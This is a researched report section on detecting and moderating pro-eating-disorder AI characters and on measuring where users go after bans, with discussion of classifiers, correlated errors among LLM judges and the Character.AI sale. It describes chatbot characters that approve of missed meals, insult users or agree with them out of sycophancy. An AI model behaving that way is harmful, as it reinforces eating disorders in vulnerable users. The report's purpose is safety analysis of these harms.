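If harmful characters are rare, most flags from classifying and probing characters will be wrong, as with a keyword filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 characters are harmful. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 900 of the harmful characters and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 900 ÷ 10,890, or about 8%. If the platform automatically removed every flagged character, it would delete about 11 harmless characters for each harmful one.

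OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) points out that small measurement errors also matter more when harm is rare. In the example, a false positive rate of 1.1% instead of 1% would add 999 mistaken flags, about as many as there are harmful characters on the platform.

### Choosing a threshold

A classifier usually returns a score, and the team chooses the threshold above which a character is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful characters but also flags more harmless ones, as these invented figures show:

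| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 60% | 0.05% | 600 | 500 | 55% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Low | 97% | 5% | 970 | 49,950 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from the middle setting to the low one finds 70 more harmful characters but also flags 39,960 more harmless ones, or about 570 for each additional harmful character. That may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a quick automatic test, but not if it takes the character offline. A team should therefore set a separate threshold for each action.

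Koko, an online peer-support service, used software and human moderators to identify posts that described a crisis. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, report that Koko relied on the software's classification alone when its confidence was above 0.95. Otherwise, three trained moderators judged the post independently, in 77 seconds on average.

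Koko's classifier had 90% precision on a test set of more than 10,000 posts. Its recall was 64% and its false positive rate was 2%, so roughly a fifth of the test posts must have described real crises. With the same error rates, precision would have been about 60% if only 5% of the posts had described crises. A team that tests its classifier on a set rich in harmful characters should likewise recalculate precision for the share expected on its platform before estimating its workload.

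### Adding a second stage

The team can probe the 10,890 flagged characters before a person reads anything. Suppose that probing has 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All characters | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Flagged again after probing | 720 | 200 | 78% |

If each flag takes five minutes to review, moderators would need about 900 hours for all the classifier's flags but only 77 for the 920 that remain after probing. However, the two stages together find 72% of the harmful characters, while the classifier alone finds 90%.

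This arithmetic assumes that the two stages make independent errors. Suppose instead that 100 of the harmful characters are companions so gentle that both stages always miss them. If the classifier flags the other 900 and probing would catch 800 of all 1,000, the team would find 800 harmful characters instead of 720. But it would never find the gentle companions, even by probing a random sample of unflagged characters, because probing always misses them.

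Shared false alarms also lower precision. If 1,000 of the 9,990 harmless characters are recovery companions and probing wrongly flags 30% of them, 480 harmless characters reach the moderators instead of 200. Precision drops from 78% to 60%, and most of the mistakes involve recovery companions.

Such overlap is likely when language models do the judging at both stages. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with this formula, in which *k* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between their errors:

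effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and two judges with the same correlation are equivalent to 1.4. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them.

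Neither study tested moderation, so the overlap may be larger or smaller there. But a team shouldn't treat agreement between two models as strong confirmation. It should have people read some designs and chats that both stages passed, and investigate user reports even when the scores are low.

### Ordering the review queue

Moderators can't read every flag at once, so the order matters. One simple way to set it is to multiply four numbers:

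priority = chance of a violation × chats expected before review × severity × age factor

In these invented cases, severity runs from 1 to 3, and the age factor is 2 if many users are probably minors and 1 otherwise:

| Character | Chance of a violation | Expected chats | Severity | Age factor | Priority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harsh coach | 0.9 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 54 |
| Companion that approves of missed meals | 0.5 | 400 | 2 | 2 | 800 |
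| Fitness coach | 0.2 | 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 400 |

The companion comes first, although the coach is more clearly harmful. Expected chats are a better guide than total chats because a new character can spread quickly and an old one may have no users left.

The weights are a matter of judgement, and a formula like this lets popularity outweigh everything else. A character that gives dangerous instructions should go straight to a moderator however few people use it. The team should also reserve some time for the oldest flags and a random sample of the rest. Otherwise, a little-used character could stay in the queue for ever, even though its 20 chats a day may all come from one very ill person.

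Age is the least reliable of the four numbers. Blake and colleagues describe how easily people can sign up to Character.AI with a false age, and note that young people share their characters on TikTok. A stated age of 25 is therefore weak evidence that a user is an adult.

### Evidence from copies, creators and links

A removed character often leaves evidence that helps moderators find the next one. Feuston, Taylor and Piper interviewed people with eating disorders about moderation, and one described opening a new Instagram account "instantly" after a ban. Character creators can also open a new account and upload a saved character again.

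To find near-copies, a program can split each design into overlapping runs of five words and divide the number of runs that two designs share by the number of distinct runs in both. If each design has 400 runs and they share 340, the similarity is 340 ÷ 460, or 0.74. Changing the character's name barely affects the similarity. For images, a program can compare fingerprints that still match after someone crops or recolours a picture.

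A near-copy of a removed character is strong evidence of harm, but a moderator should still read the part that changed, because someone may have turned a harmful coach into a recovery companion by rewriting a few lines. Kieserman and colleagues found that many Character.AI creators put several characters into one chatbot, such as a family or a classroom, so a harmful coach could also be one member of an otherwise ordinary group.

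Links to removed characters are weaker evidence, because a harmless character may share a creator, an outside catalogue or many users with them. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places* describes a large community on Twitter, now X, that criticised pro-anorexia users, often by replying to them or sharing their posts. In the retweet network, this community sat between the pro-anorexia communities and everyone else. A toxicity classifier often flagged its posts for insults and swearing. A moderation system that combined these two signals would have targeted people who opposed the harmful content.

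Recovery companions that share users with removed characters face the same risk. A link to a removed character can justify reviewing a character sooner, but moderators should base any removal on the character's own design or replies.

### What a platform can do with a harmful character

Removal is only one of the available actions, and each has its own costs:

| Action | Likely evasion | Harm if the decision was wrong |
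|---|---|---|
| Remove the character | Upload it again under another name or account | Users lose a companion and the creator loses the work |
| Hide it from search | Share its link elsewhere | The creator loses new users, perhaps without learning why |
| Set an age limit | Give a false age | Teenagers lose a character that supports recovery |
| Show a warning | Click past it | People looking for support may stay away |
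| Override its replies | Reword the request | The character refuses comfort to someone who needs it |
| Offer help | Ignore it | The user may feel dismissed |
| Sanction the creator | Open a new account | The creator loses other, harmless characters |

No study has compared these actions on a character platform. The evidence is uneven and comes from social networks, support services and general chatbots.

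**Removal.** For *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation*, Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020) interviewed 20 adults with eating disorders who had lost posts, accounts or communities to moderation. Many had kept no copies of their posts. One woman had reread old posts during recovery to check that her obsessive thoughts were becoming rarer. Another, who was trying to regain weight, felt ashamed after Instagram removed a selfie because she looked too thin. People who lost a Reddit forum also lost its advice for getting through a bad day, and some said they had nowhere else to find support.

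Removal did change what some of them published. The woman who opened a new Instagram account posted similar but less intense material there. Another stopped posting pictures of very thin people and saved them privately instead. A platform might count both as successes, since other users saw less harmful content. But both women were still ill, and a third participant said that a ban "isn't gonna make me stop having an eating disorder".

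The interviews are good evidence that removal can hurt people, but they can't show how often it does or whether the harm outweighs the benefit. Feuston and colleagues recruited only people who had experienced moderation. Someone who never saw a pro-eating-disorder post because a platform had deleted it would not have been in the sample.

Removing a character can also end a user's relationship with it. Some people interviewed for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) had formed romantic attachments to characters made by other people, and could lose access suddenly if the creator withdrew or sold the character. A platform that removes a character can reduce the loss by telling the character's users and letting them download their own messages. Feuston and colleagues suggest archiving disputed content instead of erasing it, which also lets the platform reverse a mistaken removal.

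Reddit can "quarantine" a community, which removes it from search and general feeds and adds a warning screen. The moderator of one quarantined eating-disorder community told Feuston and colleagues that hundreds of people had been joining every few weeks, but growth stopped after the quarantine. The moderator also said members spoke less because they felt watched. This is one person's account, and it doesn't separate the effect of hiding from that of the warning. Hiding still seems a sensible temporary measure for a character that has failed both automatic stages and is waiting for a moderator. It isn't enough for a confirmed pro-eating-disorder coach, because existing users can keep chatting and anyone can share the link.

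**Age limits and warnings.** An age limit suits characters that many adults would accept but that could harm a teenager, such as an ordinary weight-loss coach. It works only as well as the platform's age checks. Warnings had mixed results on Instagram, where use of the affected tags rose, but they can help people who want to avoid certain material. One of Feuston and colleagues' participants, who was in recovery, relied on other users' content warnings to scroll past posts that might have set her back. The same warning may also help someone looking for a pro-ED character recognize one.

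**Overriding replies.** A platform can place its own instruction above the creator's, or check each reply and replace those that break the rule. Unlike removal, this also works on ordinary characters that approve of missed meals because the underlying model tends to agree with users. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a related method called safe completions, which trains a model to give a partial or general answer when the details could be unsafe. Similarly, a strict coach character could keep nagging about homework but stop pressuring the user when they mention food.

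OpenAI estimates that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about self-harm and suicide by 65%. This shows a company can change such replies on a large scale, but ChatGPT is a general assistant, and a model playing a character may follow the instructions of the character's creator instead. OpenAI did not measure replies about eating disorders.

An override that triggers too easily also does harm. *Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about AI companions, classified 169 posts as complaints about filters and policies. One Character.AI user wrote that they used the service to vent and that it now filtered even comfort. The team should therefore test an override on both recovery companions and harmful characters, in short and long chats.

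**Sanctions on creators.** A ban is easy to evade, and it removes everything the person has made. Banning makes more sense for someone who repeatedly uploads the same removed character than for someone with a first violation. A creator whose character was designed to be kind but turned harmful in conversation may need only an explanation and a chance to fix it. For cases in between, the platform can review the creator's next characters before they become public.

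### Whether stricter platforms have less harmful communities

*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places* compares eating-disorder discussions on three services that moderated them differently. TikTok blocked some searches and sent people to mental health resources. Reddit relied on volunteer moderators and had banned pro-ED forums in 2018. Twitter was the most lenient, and the researchers found explicit pro-anorexia tags there, as well as communities that mostly retweeted their own members. Discussions on TikTok and Reddit focused more on recovery and were more closely connected to other subjects.

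The researchers conclude that moderation disrupts harmful communities. That may well be true, but differences between the platforms can't isolate its effect, partly because the data differ so much:

| | Twitter | TikTok | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 2.6 million tweets | 14,816 videos | 178,272 posts and 218,139 comments |
| Period | October 2022 to March 2023 | December 2016 to April 2023 | January 2019 to November 2023 |
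| Selection | Keyword search | The same keywords | Samples from 46 chosen forums |
| Network studied | Users who retweeted each other; tags used together | Tags used together | Forums that mentioned one another |

Reddit's network links whole forums, so it can't show whether individual users formed closed groups like those on Twitter. The TikTok analysis used captions and comments but not the videos, so it could have missed a harmful video with a harmless caption. Blocked searches would also make TikTok's results look better even if the same videos stayed in people's feeds.

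The platforms also attract different people and encourage different behaviour. Reddit organises discussion by subject, whereas Twitter's users follow and retweet one another. A convincing test would compare each community before and after a change in moderation with a similar one whose moderation stayed the same, which the study doesn't do. The study gives reason to suspect that leniency helps pro-ED communities grow, but it doesn't show which action a character platform should choose.

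The study did find one pattern in eating-disorder communities on both Twitter and Reddit: posts tended to express sadness, fear or anger, while replies contained more joy and love. Such support can keep people in a group whether or not the group is good for them. It also explains why removing a warm pro-ED companion may feel cruel to its users even when it is the right decision.

### Offers of help

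Offers of help are the best tested of these actions. In the Koko trial, the service randomly assigned new users to one of two versions. Both versions showed users identified as being in crisis a list of services to contact, and one also included a question about whether they would use them. Those who said they probably wouldn't could choose a reason and read a short reply. For example, people afraid that a helpline would call the police learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

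In a survey some hours later, 48.9% of respondents given the extra messages said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the others. But only 652 of the 1,580 people answered. Counting everyone who didn't answer as not having used a service lowers the figures to about 20% and 16%. The trial relied on self-reports, and one of the researchers had co-founded Koko. Eating disorders were the main concern of only 7.4% of those who agreed that they were in crisis, so the trial provides little evidence about eating disorders in particular. A later trial of the same kind of message on social media, Harvard University's *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 3)*, stopped early because too few people enrolled.

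Just over half of those unlikely to use the services said they "just want to chat", and for them a phone number is a poor substitute for a character. One of Feuston and colleagues' participants felt insulted when an app closed her account and gave her a helpline, which she took as being told to go away.

Short courses are an alternative. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, Morris and Schleider, 2022) studied three that took five to eight minutes. Tumblr offered help when someone searched for any of more than 1,300 mental health terms, including altered spellings. People completed the courses 6,179 times in about a year and reported less hopelessness or self-hatred afterwards. In *Evaluating change in body image concerns following a single session digital intervention* (2023), 525 people who had used eating-disorder search terms completed a similar course and became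 more satisfied with their bodies.

Both results compare people before and after the course, without a control group, and include only those who finished. Between 25% and 57% of those who started a Tumblr course completed it, and people who felt worse may have been more likely to leave. Kaveladze and colleagues (2025) note in *Longer single session interventions may not be better* that people are less likely to abandon shorter sessions. Despite these limits, the Tumblr system shows that a keyword list too crude to justify removals can be good enough to trigger an offer of help, because a mistaken offer takes only a few seconds of the user's time.

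Platforms should word their messages to users carefully. In the Bing trial by Yom-Tov and colleagues, which redirected people searching for pro-anorexia content, people were less likely to click on advertisements that expressed a negative view of eating disorders. Those who saw more of the advertisements also searched slightly more often for suicide. The advertisements may not have caused this, because people who search more see more of them, but a platform should check for such effects before repeating a message many times.

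A character platform should offer help in a message of its own, not through the character, because a coach that has just insulted the user isn't a credible source of help. The message could let the user choose between a text service, a phone line and a short course. None of these trials shows that offering help makes a harmful character safe, so the platform should do this in addition to the other actions.

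### Appeals

Participants in Feuston and colleagues' study found appeals opaque, and only one got an account back. Instagram restored it on condition that she remove the posts that broke its rules and stop posting such material.

For an appeal to be fair, the creator needs a notice that says which clause the character broke and quotes the line of the design or reply that broke it. A different moderator should then review the case, ideally before seeing the first moderator's reasoning. The creator should be able to submit a corrected version as well as argue that the original was acceptable. Users who relied on the character may also have evidence, such as chats in which it supported their recovery, and should have a way to send it.

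Counting successful appeals can underestimate a team's mistakes. If the platform removed all 920 characters flagged by both stages in the earlier example, 200 of the removals would be wrong. If only 40 creators appealed and won, the team might conclude that it had made 40 mistakes. The other 160 creators may have given up, missed the notice or felt too ashamed to argue. The team should therefore recheck a random sample of removals that nobody appealed.

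### Training reviewers

Moderators need enough clinical knowledge to recognise encouragement that sounds like sympathy. Yom-Tov and colleagues asked 20 members of the public and 13 eating-disorder staff to rate their ten advertisements. The two groups largely agreed on which invited people to join a community (correlation of 0.92). They agreed much less on which expressed mixed feelings about eating disorders (0.25) or would attract people looking for weight-loss tips (0.30). Ten advertisements is a small sample, but moderators face similar questions when they review companion and fitness-coach characters.

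OpenAI found that psychiatrists and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health conversations agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. A platform can't expect its moderators to be more consistent than that on its hardest cases. Their training should include several past decisions on each kind of character, explained by a clinician, and regular tests in which moderators judge the same designs separately. If they often disagree about one kind, the rule probably needs clearer wording. Cases that remain disputed should go to a small group that includes a clinician.

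### Keeping records that reveal mistakes

A moderation team can learn from an error only if it can reconstruct the decision:

| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Version of the design, classifier score and threshold | Whether the model or the threshold caused a false alarm |
| Test chats and the simulated user in each | Whether the tester pushed the character into a bad reply |
| Clause, quoted evidence, reviewer and time spent | Whether reviewers apply the rule differently or rush |
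| Flags that reviewers or probing dismissed | Harmful characters that the team had found and let go |
| Action, notice, appeal and outcome | Actions that creators often overturn |
| Later copies of a removed character | How creators evade each action |

Dismissed flags are especially worth rechecking because the team will learn faster from them than from characters that were never flagged. In the earlier example, probing dismisses 9,970 characters, of which 180 are harmful, so a random sample of 300 would contain about five harmful ones. The 989,110 characters that the classifier never flagged include only 100 harmful ones, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The team still needs to sample the unflagged characters too, because a disguise that defeats the classifier appears only among them.

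These records are sensitive because a list of people who chatted with pro-ED characters is in effect a list of people who may have an eating disorder. The platform should store decisions about characters separately from the identities of their users, limit who can connect the two, and delete chats once the appeal period and any audit are over.

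## Measuring where banned characters and their users go

Removing a harmful character ends its chats on the platform, but its users may find another character or continue elsewhere. Researchers call this displacement. People have argued since 2001 about whether removals reduce pro-eating-disorder content or only displace it.

### Eating-disorder websites

On 26 July 2001 ANAD, an American eating-disorder charity, asked Yahoo to take down the pro-anorexia sites on its servers. Four days later 21 of an estimated 115 were gone, according to TIME's *Anorexia Goes High Tech*, though Yahoo denied that the request was the reason. Other hosts, including MSN, left such sites up, according to the Academy for Eating Disorders' *Pro-Anorexia Websites*, so the owner of a deleted site could rebuild it there. TIME did not count how many of the deleted sites reopened elsewhere.

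The sociologist Antonio Casilli compares removing pro-anorexia ("pro-ana") websites to squeezing a tube of toothpaste, because content forced off one service reappears on another. In *Banning pro-ana websites?*, he adds that owners make spare copies of their sites in case a host deletes them, so pressure can increase the number of sites.

The main evidence is a pair of maps of French pro-ED websites in *Online networks of eating-disorder websites* (Casilli, Pailler and Tubaro, 2013). A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, found 559 sites in March 2010 and 593 in March 2012. Only 296 appeared both times, so nearly half of the 2010 sites had gone and a similar number of new ones had replaced them. The sites formed tight groups, and links between the groups had become rarer. The surviving sites had more links than the others and often controlled the flow of information within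 their group. Casilli and colleagues concluded that censorship drives these communities into closed clusters that health campaigns can hardly reach.

The researchers observed the site counts and links, but they inferred the role of censorship. Blogs close for many reasons, and the researchers didn't map French blogs on another subject to compare how many had closed or lost links. Tumblr and Pinterest announced their bans in February and March 2012, around the time of the second crawl, so the maps can't show what those bans did. The crawler also worked poorly on social networks, so the result would have looked much the same if bloggers in the middle of the map had moved to Facebook. Casilli himself warned that crawls don't produce representative samples.

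Many of the surviving sites had names that openly supported eating disorders, which suggests that keyword filtering wasn't much of a threat to them.

Casilli's case against censorship also draws on a simulation of riots, which contained nothing about eating disorders. Casilli's *Would online censorship be effective?* describes the simulation together with the maps, so readers can easily confuse the two. In the simulation, censorship led to steadily high violence, while its absence led to short outbreaks with peace between them.

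Later events do not fit well with the prediction that these communities would become ever more closed. *ProAna Worlds* reports that older sites were often password-protected and that the movement has since spread to social media such as Instagram. Closed groups can also form because people prefer the company of others like them. *Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Recovery Photo Sharing* (Yom-Tov, Fernandez-Luque and colleagues, 2012) studied 491 users of the photo site Flickr and found that pro-anorexia and pro-recovery users each interacted mostly within their own camp.

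### What happened after other bans

Studies of other bans have better comparisons. In 2015 Reddit closed several forums, including one for mocking fat people and one for racism. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than 100 million posts and comments to see what the forums' users did next. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) followed two Reddit communities, one of Donald Trump's supporters and one of incels, that moved to websites of their own.

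| Community | Comparison | Number of users | Behaviour of those who remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hateful Reddit forums | Similar users of other forums | More accounts than expected left Reddit | Hate speech fell by at least 80% |
| Trump supporters | The same community before it moved | Fell, with fewer newcomers | More toxic, with more signs of radicalisation |
| Incels | The same community before it moved | Fell, with fewer newcomers | No clear increase |

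The first row is good news for Reddit, but the data don't cover people after they left the site, and some may have moved to a worse forum. VICE's *Study finds that banning trolls works to some degree* also reports that the researchers built their list of hateful terms automatically from posts in the banned forums, so someone who stayed on Reddit and adopted new code words would have appeared to improve.

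Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could observe the new websites but had no similar community that stayed on its original site to compare against, so political events may explain some of the change among Trump's supporters. Their results still show why a team should measure user numbers and extremity separately, since one can fall while the other rises.

A community can also become more extreme on average without anyone in it changing. Suppose that 80 members each write one harmful post a week and 20 members each write six, for a total of 200 posts and an average of two. If only the 20 move to a new site, the average there is six, even though the total has dropped to 120 and nobody is writing more than before. To distinguish this from real radicalisation, researchers have to follow the same people before and after the move.

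Most studies of bans have examined only one or two notorious forums. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) studies a much broader case, Reddit's closure of thousands of forums in June 2020. Reddit didn't ban the forums' users, so their later comments elsewhere on the site remained visible. A character platform can likewise observe what users do next when it removes a character but leaves their accounts open.

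### A simple test for displacement

A short calculation shows how these results fit together. Suppose that a share *m* of a banned character's users move to a substitute. They use it *r* times as much as they used the original, and what they meet there is *s* times as harmful. Then, for the existing users:

harm after the ban ÷ harm before = *m* × *r* × *s*

Harm falls if the result is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Here are two invented cases:

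| | First case | Second case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of users who move (*m*) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Use of the new place (*r*) | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Harmfulness of the new place (*s*) | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| *m* × *r* × *s* | 0.72 | 1.44 |

Harm falls by 28% in the first case and rises by 44% in the second. In both, each person who moves experiences 2.4 times as much harm as before (1.5 × 1.6 and 1.2 × 2.0), so the results differ only because more people move in the second case. With that multiplier, the ban reduces harm to existing users if fewer than about 42% of them move (1 ÷ 2.4).

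A ban also protects people who would have found the character later. Suppose that without a ban, newcomers over the next year would suffer 0.8 times as much harm as the existing users, and that the ban cuts this to 0.2. In the second case, total harm is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 without a ban and 1.44 + 0.2 = 1.64 with one. The ban reduces total harm by about 9%, even though the existing users are worse off.

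Whether that trade is acceptable is a moral question that can't be answered by adding up gains and losses. Most of the people who lose were already ill, and those who gain will never know that they avoided anything. A team that accepts the trade should at least report the two groups separately and direct its offers of help to the people who lose.

In this test, it is better to define *m* as the movers' share of earlier use than as the share of people who move. The share of people can badly understate displacement, because the heaviest users probably have the strongest reason to follow a character. Suppose 20 of 100 users account for 80% of the chats, and only those 20 move. They chat as much as before with an equally harmful character, so *r* and *s* are both 1. Counting people gives a result of 0.2, even though 80% of the harmful use continues.

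The formula also assumes that people who don't move suffer no further harm. But some will turn to an ordinary character on the same platform that approves of missed meals just as readily, and others will suffer from the loss itself. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or withdrew an AI companion. They compared Reddit posts from before and after each disruption, using other Reddit communities to control for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the disruptions, and several kinds of distress rose more when the change affected the relationship more severely.

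These results may overstate the usual effect. Do and colleagues included changes short of a complete loss of the companion only if news reports or other records showed that users had reacted badly. They also measured whole communities, so some of the rise may reflect distressed people posting more often rather than more people in distress. Still, a platform shouldn't assume that losing a companion is harmless to its users.

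With rough guesses, the formula can be used to justify almost any policy. If *m* is between 0.2 and 0.5 and both *r* and *s* are between 1 and 2, the result could be anything from 0.2 to 2. Horta Ribeiro (2020) objected to an earlier attempt to compare moderation policies across a network of platforms, writing that such research shouldn't guide policy. The same caution applies to this formula, which can help a team decide what to measure but is useful for policy decisions only once the team has those measurements.

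### Why a character is easier to move than a forum

A forum is of little use to someone who moves there alone, so its members have to agree on where to go and arrive at about the same time. This may be why both communities in the 2021 study shrank. By contrast, one person can move a character by loading a saved file into another program, even one on a home computer, or by spending a few minutes copying its public description and greeting into a new character-creation form.

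People already move companions they care about to other platforms. Do and colleagues describe a study by Banks of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Many experienced the closure as a death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports interviews with people who had moved companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Le Chat and Gemini, and one who had moved to a local model. One interviewee found that the companion said the same things on Grok, but a little less poetically.

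These examples show that moving is possible, but they can't be used to estimate *m* because the people in them were deeply attached to one companion, often after a long relationship. Someone who used an insulting character for a few evenings may not bother to rebuild it, or may settle for any similar one.

Where people go may matter more than how many leave. In the crisis study by Liao and colleagues, Character.AI's characters behaved harmfully far more often than Claude Sonnet 5 did. If the same held for eating disorders, someone who moved from Character.AI to Claude would encounter less harm, and *s* would be below 1. But the chatbots in that test weren't playing imported pro-ED characters, so *s* could be higher. On a local model tuned never to refuse, it could be far above 1.

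A character saved as a file on one person's computer doesn't appear in searches or recommendation feeds, so a newcomer, such as a teenager with early symptoms, won't stumble across it. As a ban pushes more characters into private files, a larger share of its benefit goes to people who haven't yet encountered them. An outside catalogue that offers the files to strangers would undo part of this benefit.

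### What is known about Character.AI's users

Since 2022, Character.AI has tightened its filters, barred minors from open-ended chat and gone bankrupt. Each of these should have displaced users, but no published figures show where they went.

The evidence about filters comes from what users say online. *Technically Love* groups 137 Reddit posts under missing features and moving between platforms. The posts came from ten forums, but six of those were about Replika and only one was about Character.AI. Another was named after Character.AI "runaways". Some users evidently left or wanted to, but the posts don't capture those who left quietly, and users who announce that they are leaving may return within a week.

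The restriction on minors should be more informative because it had a clear date. Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would stop open-ended conversations for under-18s by 25 November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). The Kentucky Attorney General, who is suing the company, points out that minors could still use other features, including one called Stories.

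A 15-year-old who lost open-ended chat could stop using chatbots, switch to Stories, open an account with a false age or go to another service. The company's user count wouldn't distinguish switching to Stories from opening an account with a false age, since both leave an active account. Blake and colleagues report anecdotes of young people still gaining access. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes some users who thought the restrictions too broad because teenagers also used the apps for comfort and creative work. That is a reason to look for another service, but the quotations don't show how many did.

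The company's total number of users apparently fell. Kieserman and colleagues cite more than 20 million active users, whereas the chief executive's sworn declaration of October 2026 gives about 12 million a month. The age restriction may not explain the difference. Rijo (2026) points out in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that the declaration doesn't specify whether the 12 million dates from before or after the restriction. The two figures may also count users differently. According to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, the company had also introduced advertising and made its product worse to save money, and adults could have left for either reason.

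Outside researchers could still compare visits to rival platforms before and after November 2025. An unusual rise at several of them in late November would suggest that users had moved there, but visit counts can't show whether the new visitors were minors or what they talked about.

### The bankruptcy and the sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said the platform was still running but would close unless someone made a suitable offer to continue it. The warning alone may have led some people to copy their characters elsewhere, so a study of the sale's effect needs a baseline from before 12 October.

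Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed on 13 November, made the opening bid of $10 million for Character.AI. The judge approved the company as the opening bidder on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. The New York investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the company, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

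In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2 December 2026), Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs as the winner, with a bid worth more than $32 million. The News International puts the cash part at $24.7 million. The buyer would get the brand, apps and models, and adult users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Both sales still needed court approval at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them around 31 December. If the main sale fell through, the backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, could buy the platform.

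The same announcement promises that no accounts or data of under-18 users will go to Smirks and Pangs, but it doesn't say whether Character.AI will delete them. The promise also depends on the ages that users gave. The states that opposed the sale counted 2.1 million minors' accounts in the United States, but that count includes only accounts whose users declared an age under 18 (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). The account of a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult would presumably be transferred with the adults' accounts.

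Deleting the chats might not remove everything either. The company trains its models on conversations, and Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, notes that a model can retain personal information from its training. The FTC, the American consumer regulator, has ordered other companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data. Such an order here would also change how every character on the platform behaves and might displace more users than any ban.

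### A plan for measuring displacement

A team that wants to know whether its removals work should choose its outcomes before it starts. Otherwise it could pick whichever one improved. The number of characters removed is a poor choice because it measures the team's effort. Better outcomes are chats with pro-ED characters, newcomers' first contacts with them, the share of earlier use that moves elsewhere, and recovery companions removed by mistake. The team should estimate the first two from random samples that people review, not from the filter's flags. It should also write down in advance what result would make it change course.

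The team also needs a comparison group, which it can get when it introduces a new classifier. Because it can't check ten million characters in a day, it can choose at random which parts of the platform to check first, then compare them with the parts it hasn't checked yet. Urgent cases still go straight to a moderator. It would be hard to defend leaving a confirmed pro-eating-disorder coach online for a month just to have a comparison group.

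Users who move between the parts can spoil this comparison. Suppose that each part has 1,000 chats a week with harmful characters. The team removes the characters in the first part, and 400 of their weekly chats shift to similar characters in the second:

| | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chats before | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chats after | 0 | 1,400 | 1,400 |

A simple comparison suggests that the removals prevented 1,400 chats, but the total fell by only 600. The team can reduce this error by choosing parts that share few users, such as different languages, and by always reporting the total as well. When a change affects everyone at once, as the age restriction did, the next best option is the method of Do and colleagues, which uses earlier trends and unaffected communities to forecast what would have happened without the change, then compares the forecast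 with what did happen.

Re-uploads are the easiest kind of displacement to track because the platform holds both the removed design and the new one. The team should record how soon a near-copy appears, whether the same account uploaded it and how many people use it. Use matters more than the number of copies. If 100 removed characters had 50,000 chats a month and 40 of them return and get 6,000 a month in total, 40% of the characters have come back but only 12% of the use. The team should also check whether users have more chats about not eating with ordinary characters after the removals, since users can move to those characters without anyone uploading a new one.

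Other platforms are harder to observe. Because harmful characters are rare, a random sample would contain too few to show reliably whether their number has doubled. Searching other platforms for copies of characters the team has removed is more efficient. Platforms could exchange fingerprints of confirmed harmful designs without sharing anything about users. A copy on another platform shows that the character moved, and its chat count gives a rough idea of whether people followed.

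Private files and local programs leave no public trace, so the team has to ask people. A voluntary survey of adults could ask what they used after a character disappeared, how often, and whether the replacement was harsher or kinder. The answers would give rough values for *r* and *s*, but the estimate of *m* will be unreliable. Suppose the team invites 1,000 people, 200 answer, and 60 say they moved. That is 30% of respondents, but the true share of all 1,000 could be from 6% to 86%, depending on what the other 800 did. Eating-disorder clinics could also ask patients about chatbots, although their patients will be more severely ill than most users.

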